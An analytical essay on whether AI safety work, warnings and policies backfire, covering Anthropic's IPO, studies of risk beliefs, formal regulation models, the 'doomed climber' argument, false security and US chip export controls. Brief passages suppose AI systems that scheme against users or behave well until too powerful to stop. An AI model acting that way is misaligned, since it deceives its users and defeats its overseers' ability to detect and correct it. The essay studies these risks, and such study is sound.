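Ten weeks after Amodei's essay, on 19 November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the offering raised $81.3 billion, more than any before it. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares closed 17% above the offer price on a day when American stock indexes hit seven-month lows. A critic could reasonably point out that Anthropic held this record offering after its own staff had warned of human extinction.

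The offer price of $83 valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, about 55% more than the $965 billion at which private investors had valued it in May. But in mid-September the company had hoped to raise up to $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion, according to the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (2026). The final valuation was about 25% lower than that. Neither comparison shows what Anthropic would have raised without the warnings.

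The 17% gain on the first day is also weak evidence. Companies often set the offer price low to make sure all the shares sell, so the gain partly reflects how cautious Anthropic's bankers were. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June, so investors were already willing to buy very large new listings before Coxon resigned.

Nvidia's value, by contrast, fell 29%, from $5.08 trillion on 14 September to $3.6 trillion by 19 November. The fall had several possible causes, so it doesn't establish that the warnings cooled the boom, as someone defending them could argue. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) describes investors who were nervous about volatile markets and a possible AI bubble, as well as growing public unease about the technology. Before trading opened on 14 September, market watchers expected the calls for restraint to do little lasting damage, according to Bloomberg's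 *Anthropic's AI Warning May Weigh on Chips, But Trade Seen Intact* (2026). If they were right, something else caused most of the later fall.

A share price can also fall even though the critics' mechanism is working. Suppose a warning persuades investors that AI is more powerful than they had thought, which adds 4% to the price, but also makes them expect strict regulation, which takes off 7%. The price falls by 3%, so the warning has reduced investors' enthusiasm overall, although it has done partial harm by attracting some of them. If the first effect were 7% and the second 4%, the price would rise by 3%, and the warning would have increased enthusiasm despite making regulation more likely.

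Higher share prices don't always mean more danger, either. The analyst Dan Ives predicted that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and others would use the time to catch up. In that case, a warning could reduce spending at the leading companies and still make the race more crowded. Roytburg notes that Z.AI, a Chinese AI company, raised $5 billion that weekend. A sale of that size takes time to arrange, so Amodei's essay is very unlikely to have caused it.

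OpenAI's postponed listing is the clearest sign of an effect on fundraising, because Altman gave safety as a reason. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) reports that he told Fortune now would be an "ill-advised moment" to go public. If he meant it, fear of AI delayed one of the largest fundraisings in the industry, the opposite of the effect critics predict. But he may have had commercial reasons to wait and preferred to talk about safety. OpenAI's earlier plans for the listing, and its reasons for changing them, would show which explanation is right.

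### Risk news and share returns over ten years

Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, uses news from 2016 to 2025 rather than from a single week. Shen collected 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from that period that contained at least one AI term and one risk term, used software to sort them into recurring topics, and matched the topics to a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. Four of the seven produced a usable daily measure of news: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and environmental harm.

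For each share, Shen estimated how strongly its price moved when there was unexpectedly heavy news of each kind. Only the response to news about misinformation was reliably related to returns. The shares that responded most positively to this news earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than those that responded least positively, or about 6% to 7% a year, after adjusting for other known influences on returns.

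The label "misinformation" is a little misleading, because the measure peaked mainly when newspapers covered AI policy, including the EU's AI Act, American executive orders and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets the result to mean that such news makes future rules clearer, and that investors demand a higher return on shares that do badly when the rules are unclear. This is a finding about regulation, and it doesn't show that frightening news attracts money to AI.

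Extinction warnings would mostly belong in a different category, the safety and failures of AI systems, which Shen could not test because it produced no usable measure. The study also compares some companies' shares with others', so a warning that made investors keener on every AI company could have little effect on its results.

Simply comparing warnings with investment over time would be a worse analysis, because improvements in AI could explain the growth in both. The proportion of Wall Street Journal articles about AI risk rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025, while investment in AI grew enormously.

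### What warnings make people believe

Experiments can test the earlier step of whether warnings change what people think. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, asked the audience to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies developed it largely unimpeded. About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both before and after the talk.

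The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this was a move of only one range, because people had to choose from seven ranges. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the people surveyed, 29 raised their estimate, 6 lowered it and 54 didn't change it. People who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 percentage points on average, while none of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

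There was no control group, so we don't know how much of the change came from the arguments. People who have just listened to a speaker may feel they ought to agree with him, as Kestin and Soares acknowledge. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the least convinced left early, the measured average change would be too high. The organisers could have dealt with some of these problems by randomly assigning people to answer either before or after the talk, and following up with everyone a month later. The audience was also unusual in that 93% agreed, even before the talk, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

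Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three experiments with control groups, involving 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers randomly assigned participants to read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, about its immediate harms or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is good evidence against another backfire claim, that talk of extinction distracts the public from problems AI is already causing. However, participants read the headlines in an online survey, and the increase in concern may not last.

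A smaller study, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers and randomly assigned each to read one of four texts. Three were warnings, including an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated their agreement with nine statements before and after reading. With about 28 people per text, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.9 points or more between two groups on a five-point scale, or somewhat smaller ones if people's answers were stable.

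In the answers Field collected before the reading, experts who thought people had overstated the catastrophic risks tended to want AGI sooner, and those who took the risks more seriously tended to want it later. If the critics' mechanism were typical, we might expect the reverse. But this is only an association, and the mechanism may depend on a few unusual people.

None of this research measured investment, and concern is a poor proxy for it. An investor might think there is a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone and a 90% chance that AI shares will double. Extinction would make every other investment worthless too, so the risk of it gives the investor no financial reason to avoid AI shares. A warning could therefore make someone both more frightened and more eager to invest. Aschenbrenner later started an investment fund based on his view that AGI was coming soon.

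### A study that would answer the question

An experiment on investment would have to separate the warning from the good news about AI that usually comes with it. Researchers could give professional investors the same briefing on a new AI system, including its test results. Half of the investors, chosen at random, would also read a statement by a well-known scientist that systems like this could lead to human extinction. Each investor would then divide $1,000 between a fund of AI companies and a broad stock market fund, and keep whatever the money was worth a year later.

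If the share that investors put into AI has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, about 700 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference. A third group could read the same warning with a call for a slowdown added. If the plain warning increased investment and the version with the call reduced it, that would explain why people might react differently to Coxon than to Amodei. The researchers should also ask participants how powerful they think the system is, since the mechanism the critics propose requires that belief to rise first.

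Universities could run a similar test with students by randomly choosing which sections of an introductory computing course include a lecture on extinction risk. A year later they could count the students' applications to AI companies, counting safety jobs separately. To study share prices, researchers should publish a list of warnings and their rules for choosing dates before they look at returns. They should then compare returns for impressive AI releases that came with a prominent warning and equally impressive releases that didn't.

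These studies would still miss the people whose reactions matter most. If a warning made 9,999 readers slightly less willing to invest in AI and inspired one to start a leading AI company, the average effect would be reassuring even though the warning might have backfired.

Perhaps a few hundred people in the world could found or fund such a company. A safety organisation could randomly choose which of them to invite to a private briefing, then record what both groups funded over the next three years. But if 5% would have backed a new AI company anyway and the briefing doubled this to 10%, researchers would need about 430 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and there may not be that many.

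Researchers could also compare everyone who founded a major AI company or led one of its first funding rounds with similar entrepreneurs and investors who didn't, using dated emails and notes to find out who had come across the warnings beforehand. If 60% of the first group had, compared with 30% of the second, the association would be strong, but it could arise because people who are already fascinated by AI are more likely both to read warnings about it and to start AI companies. To rule that out, researchers would need cases where chance decided who heard the warning, such as a conference that had more applicants than places and chose among them by lottery.

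Because so few people are involved, process tracing would often be more informative than statistics. Safety organisations could make it much easier by keeping a dated record of the founders and investors they brief, and by asking each one beforehand what they already plan to build or fund.

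## Arguments and formal models in which safety work does harm

Some backfire claims rest only on reasoning about how people would probably behave, with no emails, share prices or experiments to support them. The reasoning may be a single paragraph or a formal model, which states its assumptions as equations and works out what follows. Both are argued mechanisms, the lowest grade of evidence. We can still assess such a claim by identifying its assumptions and asking what we would observe if they were true.

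### How a weak rule could make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, analyse a game between two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose AI system, and a specialist, such as a healthcare company, adapts it for one field and takes it to market. Events happen in this order:

1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.
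2. The developer invests in the system's performance and safety.
3. The specialist sees the result and adds to it. It can't make the system less safe.
4. The companies share the revenue in a fixed proportion.

Each company pays for its own improvements, and each further improvement costs more than the last. If either company pulls out, neither earns anything.

In the paper's simplest example, performance and safety don't affect each other's cost, so we can look at safety alone. Each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue, which the companies split equally, and adding an amount *x* costs *x*². A company that adds 0.25 gains 0.125 in revenue and spends 0.0625. Adding more or less would leave it with a smaller profit, so without a rule each company adds 0.25 and the product's safety is 0.5. The paper's formulas give these results for different rules:

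| Minimum safety level | Developer adds | Specialist adds | Total safety | Developer's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.4 for the specialist | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.6 for the specialist | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| 0.5 for the developer, 1.0 for the specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

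The developer gets half the revenue, so it would like the specialist to add more than 0.25, but it can't force the specialist to. Under a required safety minimum of 0.4, the specialist has to provide all 0.4 if the developer adds nothing. The developer then earns 0.2 without spending anything, slightly more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing in safety, and the product ends up less safe than it would have been without the rule.

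With a minimum of 0.6, the developer still contributes nothing, but the specialist has to make the product safer than it would otherwise be. The specialist loses money on safety and stays in the market only because its earnings from performance exceed that loss. A minimum below 0.375 changes nothing, because half of that minimum is less than the 0.1875 the developer already earns. In this example, a rule for the specialist backfires only if the minimum is between 0.375 and 0.5, and it reduces the product's safety by at most a quarter.

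Regulating both companies can work much better. In the last row, both earn more than they would without regulation, because neither can leave all the work to the other. A rule for the developer alone never backfires in this game.

Laufer and colleagues prove that at least one weak rule for the specialist will backfire if costs rise with the square of the investment, as they do here, and both companies are willing to invest in both safety and performance without a rule. The second condition fails if making a system safer makes it much more expensive to improve its performance. Laufer and colleagues also simulated three ways for the companies to negotiate how to share the revenue, and some rules backfired under each.

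For a minimum safety standard to backfire, it must also be no higher than the level of safety the market would have reached without it. A regulator who knew that level could avoid the problem by setting a higher standard. This is harder in practice because safety has many parts, and a law could be strict about privacy but require less protection against dangerous advice than companies already provide.

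Researchers could look for this effect because the EU's AI Act and some other laws distinguish between developers and the companies that deploy their systems. If the game is accurate, then after a rule that mainly targets specialists, developers will cut back their own safety work, and products that used to exceed the new minimum will fall to exactly that level. A memo in which a developer drops a safety test because its customers now have to run it would be strong direct evidence of the effect. If products stay above the minimum, even when the minimum is only slightly below their earlier level, the game is a poor description of that market.

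### What a formal model can establish

The proof shows that a safety rule can make a product less safe even if everyone obeys the rule and nobody makes a mistake. This refutes the claim that a minimum standard can do no harm. The proof does not depend on any facts about real AI companies, but it identifies conditions under which the harm occurs, and researchers can check for those.

Laufer and colleagues don't show that those conditions hold in the AI industry. They mostly study a single specialist and leave competition among specialists and among developers to later work. They also assume that a specialist can only add safety, though they note that adapting a system can weaken its safeguards.

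The proof also doesn't show how large the effect would be. A fall from 0.5 to 0.4 in the example doesn't mean 20% more accidents, because the units don't correspond to anything we could count. The theorem covers infinitely many games, but it doesn't show how often real laws backfire, because only some rules backfire in each game and regulators may seldom choose them.

Models with different assumptions can support opposite policies. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), the companies that use an AI system bear costs when it goes wrong, so they will pay more for a safer one. More competition among these companies generally increases investment in safety. UChicago Harris (2026) summarises a model by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn in which companies race to build AGI first, and more competition makes them spend a smaller share of their resources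 on safety. In that model, restricting computing power can also reduce safety when there are few companies, because they would have spent some of the extra resources on safety. Both models could be right about different parts of the industry. Which one applies in a particular case depends on whether the companies involved are mainly trying to be first or to sell something reliable.

A model may also predict a harmful reaction without predicting backfire. Suppose a new safety technique halves the risk of each step in AI development, and companies respond by taking 50% more steps. Total risk is still about 25% lower than before. The technique backfires only if they take more than twice as many steps.

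A reaction that large is more plausible if companies respond sharply to small changes in risk. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two companies can keep racing forever if the risk of disaster is below a threshold, but not if it is above it. A technique that lowered the risk from just above the threshold to just below it might therefore start a race. The same technique would be much less likely to backfire if the risk were already far below the threshold.

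Researchers can test some assumptions in the laboratory. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a game were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. This supports an assumption about how competitors behave, although people playing a game have much less to lose than the head of an AI company. The experiment didn't test whether a safety measure would increase total risk.

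### The doomed rock climber

A climber is four feet off the ground on a cliff that you are certain she will fall from. She asks for chalk to improve her grip. If you give it to her, she will climb higher before she falls, and she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, argue that some efforts to make AI safe are like the chalk. Their argument has four premises:

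1. AI will certainly fail badly at some point, for example by directly causing at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. With safety measures, we should expect AI to be more powerful when it first fails.
4. We shouldn't do something if we expect it to make things worse.

If all four premises are true, we shouldn't take the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present the argument as a puzzle for people who find the conclusion unacceptable, since they have to decide which premise to reject.

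The third premise is false of many safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues say their argument doesn't apply to sterilising surgical instruments, because sterilising them doesn't make them more dangerous later. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, a commenter objects that many safety advocates mainly want a pause in AI development. A pause keeps the climber where she is, so the argument gives no reason to oppose one. Cappelen and colleagues list a ban on some kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their argument.

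The premise is more plausible for techniques that make companies willing to deploy stronger systems. Company records would support it if they showed that managers approved a more powerful system only because a new safety technique was ready. If the managers had planned to deploy the system either way, the technique didn't cause the deployment.

### Is failure certain?

The conclusion depends heavily on the first premise. Suppose that without a safety measure AI will fail early and kill 10,000 people, while with the measure any failure will come later and kill a million. If the later failure is certain, the measure causes 990,000 more deaths. But if the measure reduces the chance of that failure to below 1%, it lowers the expected number of deaths. At 0.5%, for example, the expected number is 5,000, half the number without the measure.

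Cappelen and colleagues reply that the potential harm may keep growing as AI becomes more powerful. If the later failure would kill a billion people, the break-even point falls to one in 100,000. Safety would have to become almost perfect, and they give three reasons to doubt that it can:

- Every safety measure depends on something fallible, such as a programmer, a regulator or an off switch.
- Near-perfect safety requires very precise control, whereas harm doesn't. Hitting a bullseye is much harder than hitting the wall.
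- Even if AI's power to protect people generally keeps pace with its power to harm them, the balance will fluctuate, and one bad moment could be enough.

These are good reasons to think that the risk will never be zero, but that doesn't make failure certain. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the chance of failure is 63% over a century and approaches certainty after that. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the chance that AI ever fails is only about 2%. Human fallibility may eventually stop the risk from falling, but if it levels off at one in a million a year, failure won't become more likely than not for almost 700,000 years. To defend the premise, Cappelen and colleagues would need to estimate how fast the risk is falling and where it will stop.

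The argument is also weaker if an early failure would already kill everyone, because a later one could then hardly be worse. Cappelen and colleagues accept that if there is a maximum level of damage, their argument applies only until AI could cause it. They add that there may be no maximum, because an AI could enslave and torture people instead of killing them. But someone who expects the next generation of AI to be able to cause extinction has little reason to withhold safety work.

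### Does delay bring no learning?

A safety measure that delays failure gives researchers more time to prevent it. Cappelen and colleagues would answer that the danger also grows during that time, so the delay helps only if safety improves faster.

People could also learn from the failure itself. A climber who breaks her ankle may become more careful than one who only gets a bruise, so a more serious first failure might do more to prevent later ones. Cappelen and colleagues reply that if safety measures make one climb worse, they make every climb worse, because the same reasoning applies each time. They add that the same fallible people would have to put any lessons into practice.

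The first reply works only if the climbs are independent, but people learn from each climb, and this affects later ones. Suppose that without safety measures a first failure kills 10,000 people, nobody learns much, and a second kills a million. With safety measures, the first failure kills 50,000, and governments are alarmed enough to prevent a second. The first failure is five times as deadly, but total deaths are about 95% lower. Cappelen and colleagues call it somewhat naive to hope that one serious failure would end all climbing, but admit that they have no "knock down argument" against that hope.

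They also give an example in which the first disaster is the wrong thing to measure. A terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and we can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but we should obviously save it. They argue that AI is different because the later disasters aren't certain and an early one might help to prevent them.

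Cappelen has also argued, with Simon Goldstein and Hawthorne, that early accidents can be useful warnings. If safety work prevents them, the public may become complacent and a ban on dangerous research may become less likely. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, object that a dangerous AI might behave well until it is too powerful to stop, so the warnings might never come. They add that companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable technical fault. Sterri and Skjelbred also doubt that it is ethical to let people come to harm for the sake of a ban that may never happen.

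Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they want campaigners to use accidents that happen, and don't support causing them. Campaigners can follow this advice and still try to prevent accidents, and those who had tried would probably be more credible after one happened.

The history of smaller AI failures could help settle how much people learn from them. If companies fix a fault after an accident and it stays fixed in later, more powerful systems, safety is keeping up, at least in that respect. If the same kind of fault keeps returning and does more damage each time, the climbing argument becomes more plausible.

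### Visible and hidden problems

Wei Dai argues that solving the problems leaders can see brings forward a dangerous system's release and leaves less time for the problems they can't see. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* gives the example of a system that helps terrorists build biological weapons, a danger most AI companies can see. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists some problems that Dai considers harder to recognise, such as the possibility that AI systems will be too poor at philosophy to help with safety research.

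Suppose leaders will release a very powerful system as soon as the visible problems are solved, which will take ten years. Each year there is a 10% chance that researchers will solve the hidden problems, if they haven't already. There is then a 35% chance that the hidden problems remain unsolved at release. If extra work on the visible problems brings the release forward to year seven, that chance rises to 48%.

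The result is different if leaders would release the system in year seven regardless, because the extra work then doesn't change the date and the system comes out with its visible problems solved. One commenter on Dai's essay doubts that leaders would wait, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". This is weak evidence, because officials may have settled the contract before the incident, and they might tolerate an offensive chatbot but not one that could escape control.

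Dai answers a similar objection by restricting the argument to problems that would delay a release. This makes the argument easier to defend, but it applies to less safety work, and perhaps to very little if competition pushes companies to release systems regardless.

Work on visible problems may also be a step towards work on hidden ones. Dai reads Christiano's defence of RLHF this way, and asks in response whether it would be safer and more valuable to work on some even less visible problem. Dai thinks explaining a hidden problem to leaders is almost as good as solving it, because they would then be unlikely to release a system until someone had solved it.

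The most useful evidence would be a release decision that depended on a safety result. If a company's records show that it held a model back because of a particular fault and released it days after fixing that fault, the fix brought the release forward. If it released the model on the planned date without fixing the fault, work on faults of that kind probably doesn't speed up releases. Dai's argument also depends on people using the extra time to make progress on hidden problems, so researchers should check what safety teams worked on during past delays.

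### False security

Dai worries about what happens after researchers solve a visible problem, while Karnofsky describes a case in which they have solved less of it than people believe. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he imagines research on methods for detecting whether an AI is scheming against its users. Such a method might work but make people "think the problem is solved more than it is" and move on to other things.

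Whether a safety measure backfires depends on which other precautions people give up because of it. Suppose ten AI systems are secretly dangerous, and a company's existing precautions, such as slow release and close monitoring, would stop seven of them from doing harm. A new test detects six of the ten. If the company relies on the test alone, four dangerous systems get through instead of three, so the test has backfired. If the company keeps its other precautions and they still stop 70% of the systems the test misses, only about one gets through. The test does more harm than good only if the other precautions weaken so much that they stop fewer than a quarter of the systems it misses.

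The similar claim about naloxone has weak support, which is a reason to want evidence before accepting this one. But AI companies may not behave like drug users, because competition gives them a strong incentive to drop expensive precautions.

Karnofsky also suggests that a promising method could draw people away from an approach that would have worked. Researchers could trace where the people and money for a popular method came from. If they came from outside AI safety, the method probably displaced little. If they came from another line of safety research that was producing results, the concern is more serious, although nobody could be sure that the abandoned research would have succeeded.

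False security would be easier to test by experiment. Researchers could plant a dangerous fault in a system and ask experienced safety staff to decide whether to release it. Half of the staff, chosen at random, would see a genuine result from a detection method that had missed the fault. If that half ordered fewer further tests and released the system more often than the other half, the result would have given them false security. The researchers should repeat the experiment with faults that the method does detect, to compare the number of dangerous releases it prevents with the number it causes.

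## Chip export controls and China's AI industry

In October 2022, the United States banned the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Critics say the controls have backfired by pushing China to build its own chip industry, but several other causes could have produced the same growth. The Chinese government was already spending heavily on computing, and AI developers everywhere were learning to do more with each chip. Researchers can hold such factors constant in a formal model, but nobody could do so when the ban was imposed.

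### What the controls were for

The US government restricted sales of advanced chips and the equipment for making them. *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, gives mainly military reasons. It says China was using such chips to develop weapons and speed up military decisions, and also to commit human rights abuses. A few days later, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022), officials described a broader aim, to "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. The officials were quoting a speech in which Sullivan (2022), then the national security adviser, described computing as a source of economic growth as well as military strength.

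Some people support the controls for safety reasons. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had campaigned for the controls in order to keep future options open. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes slowing the most advanced AI while "holding the line on export controls". The idea is that American companies can slow down only if Chinese companies can't use the time to overtake them.

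| Aim | The controls backfired if, compared with a world without them: |
|---|---|
| Weaken China's military | Its armed forces have better AI |
| Preserve the American lead | Chinese AI is closer to American AI |
| Allow more time for safety | Developers are under more pressure to rush, or the two governments cooperate less |

Most of the public evidence concerns the American lead, but some concerns cooperation, including some signs of resentment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry described Amodei's first essay on slowing down as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". But the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so the controls haven't ended all cooperation.

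### Two controls with opposite effects

Castellano (2026), in *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, argues that the controls may give Chinese chipmakers something that subsidies never could. The Korea Daily's *NVIDIA AI Chip* (2026) describes a temporary setback for Chinese AI that speeds up self-reliance in the long term. The mechanism is plausible, since companies that can't buy Nvidia's chips have to buy Chinese ones, and Chinese chipmakers can spend the revenue on improving them. A similar argument is that laboratories with fewer chips have to learn to train models more efficiently.

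The argument that export controls help Chinese chipmakers applies only to the ban on selling chips to China, which protects them from their strongest competitor. The ban on selling them chipmaking equipment makes it harder for them to produce anything. McGuire's article in favour of the controls, *China's AI Chip Deficit*, reports that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, can't move beyond a manufacturing process that Nvidia last used for a chip released in 2020. So even if the chip ban helped Chinese chipmakers, the controls as a whole may not have.

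### How good are Chinese chips, and how many are there?

McGuire's forecasts from December 2025 make generous assumptions about Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips made by Huawei | 0.8 million | 2 million | 4 million |
| AI chips made by Nvidia | 4.5 million | 6.75 million | 10.1 million |
| Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's | 5% | 4% | 2% |

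Huawei is projected to make five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025, but its share of computing power is projected to fall by more than half because Nvidia's chips are improving much faster. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip, now five times as powerful as Huawei's, to be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. Critics of the controls can cite the first row of the table and supporters can cite the last, but neither row shows what Huawei would have made without the controls.

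These are forecasts by a supporter of the controls, and they cover only one Chinese company. In September 2026, Alibaba's chief executive called the company's new chip the most powerful in China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026). But the forecast about quality has been accurate so far. David Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, reports that Huawei's latest chip, after three months on the market, was still behind a chip Nvidia launched in 2022.

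Evidence about bottlenecks is more useful because it shows what limits production. An analyst quoted in *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) says that SMIC is running at 98% of capacity and that buyers such as the AI laboratory DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips. McGuire cites an estimate that in 2025 Huawei could have had up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon inside its chips) but only enough high-bandwidth memory to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips. The United States had restricted exports of that memory in December 2024. Chipmakers that can't meet existing demand gain little at first from new customers, so these figures suggest that the controls have slowed Chinese chipmaking so far.

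### Would China have built its own chips anyway?

In the 2022 announcement, an American official said that China had "poured resources" into supercomputing and wanted to be a world leader in AI by 2030. That ambition predates the controls, so it can't have been a response to them. But the US government had begun restricting chipmaking equipment during Trump's first term, so some Chinese plans from before October 2022 may have been a reaction to American pressure.

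A partial test came in December 2025, when the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than any it could sell there before. If Chinese companies were buying Chinese chips only because they had no choice, they should have switched back. Kok and colleagues report that the Chinese government instead urged them to buy Chinese chips and withheld approval for a shipment of about 600,000 H200s. This favours industrial policy as the explanation, since the Chinese government was keeping out chips that the American government was willing to let Nvidia sell.

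It isn't conclusive, because three years of controls may have convinced Beijing that America could cut off the chip supply at any time. In that case, the controls helped cause the industrial policy. McGuire suggests another motive, that Beijing refused an earlier Nvidia chip to bargain for better ones. Chinese budgets and internal plans from before and after October 2022 would help separate these explanations. If the later spending was already in the earlier plans, the controls added little to it.

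### Smuggled, rented and stockpiled chips

Chinese companies have had far more computing power than Chinese factories could supply. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. Public estimates of Huawei's output that year range from 200,000 to 400,000. The rest had to come from earlier years or from other suppliers:

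- **Legal purchases.** Chips that a company bought before a ban keep working after it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) adds that American officials took months to restrict chips designed for running finished models. Nvidia still had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025.
- **Smuggling.** Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. Chinese customs records show 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending. Some of this is innocent, because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them. But many of the servers that passed through Malaysia and Indonesia were too expensive to be ordinary ones.
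- **Foreign factories.** TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly made nearly three million dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Some of the chips that critics count as a Chinese success may therefore have come from Taiwan.
- **Rental.** Overseas data centres supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies until the United States restricted this in November 2026.

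All of this favours loopholes as an explanation for Chinese progress. It also makes the years since 2022 a poor test of what China would do without American chips, because it has never had to do without them.

### Did the shortage make Chinese laboratories more efficient?

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months, according to the research group Epoch AI. Stanford University's AI Index found that the gap had "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model ahead by only 2.7% in March 2026, Business Today (2026) reports. Both findings can be right if, for example, the best scores rise by 0.4% a month, since a 2.7% lead would then equal about seven months of progress.

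Chinese laboratories could stay this close with a third as many chips even without unusual efficiency. McGuire reports that the computing power needed to train a leading model has grown 4.2-fold each year. At that rate, an equally efficient country with a third of the computing power would reach each level about nine months later, and one with a sixth would be 15 months behind. CSIS counted chips without adjusting for their quality, so a sixth may be closer to the truth. In that case, Chinese laboratories would be about eight months closer than expected from their computing power alone.

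Greater efficiency could account for those months, as could distillation (training a model on a better model's answers) or putting most of China's best chips into a few large training runs. RAND makes the related point that controls have less effect on a single training run than on a whole industry.

Even if Chinese laboratories became more efficient, American ones did too. Suppose that over three years American laboratories learned to do eight times as much with each chip and Chinese laboratories ten times as much. If the controls caused the whole difference, they made Chinese laboratories 1.25 times as efficient as they would otherwise have been, not ten times. The controls could also have made Chinese laboratories less efficient than they would otherwise have been. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that efficient methods leak quickly between countries and that researchers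 need computing power to discover new ones. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the direction of Chinese AI to government policy as well as to constraints on the industry.

Chinese developers describe the shortage as a handicap. McGuire reports that DeepSeek has repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint, including in a technical paper in December 2025. After the rental restrictions, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Alibaba's chief executive said his company might build fewer data centres. These executives may want an excuse for slow progress, but they had little reason to alarm investors needlessly. A shortage of chips could still make a laboratory more efficient, but if it had helped these companies overall, we would expect at least some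 of them to say so.

### What each side stands to gain

Before the controls, Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would only speed up Chinese self-reliance and that America should keep China dependent on American technology. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI companies, and a Chinese researcher quoted by Stan cited this as a reason to doubt Amodei's motives. American officials also have an interest in defending their own policy.

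Chinese state media have conflicting incentives, because they want America to lift the controls but also want to show that the controls are failing. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, reports that Chinese analysts expect tighter controls to limit access to advanced computing power and think they could speed up the shift to Chinese chips. Independent researchers at RAND similarly conclude that the controls have substantially slowed China, although they call the enforcement "too little, too late".

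People with opposing interests therefore agree that the controls hurt Chinese AI in the short run and give China a stronger reason to replace American chips. They disagree mainly about how large the second effect will be.

### When the long run arrives

Rhodium Group estimates the future ratio of US computing power to that of Chinese companies under two policies. Under the looser one, Chinese companies can rent American chips through large American cloud companies. Under the stricter one, Washington blocks rental and smuggling and stops H200 sales.

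| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Stricter | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

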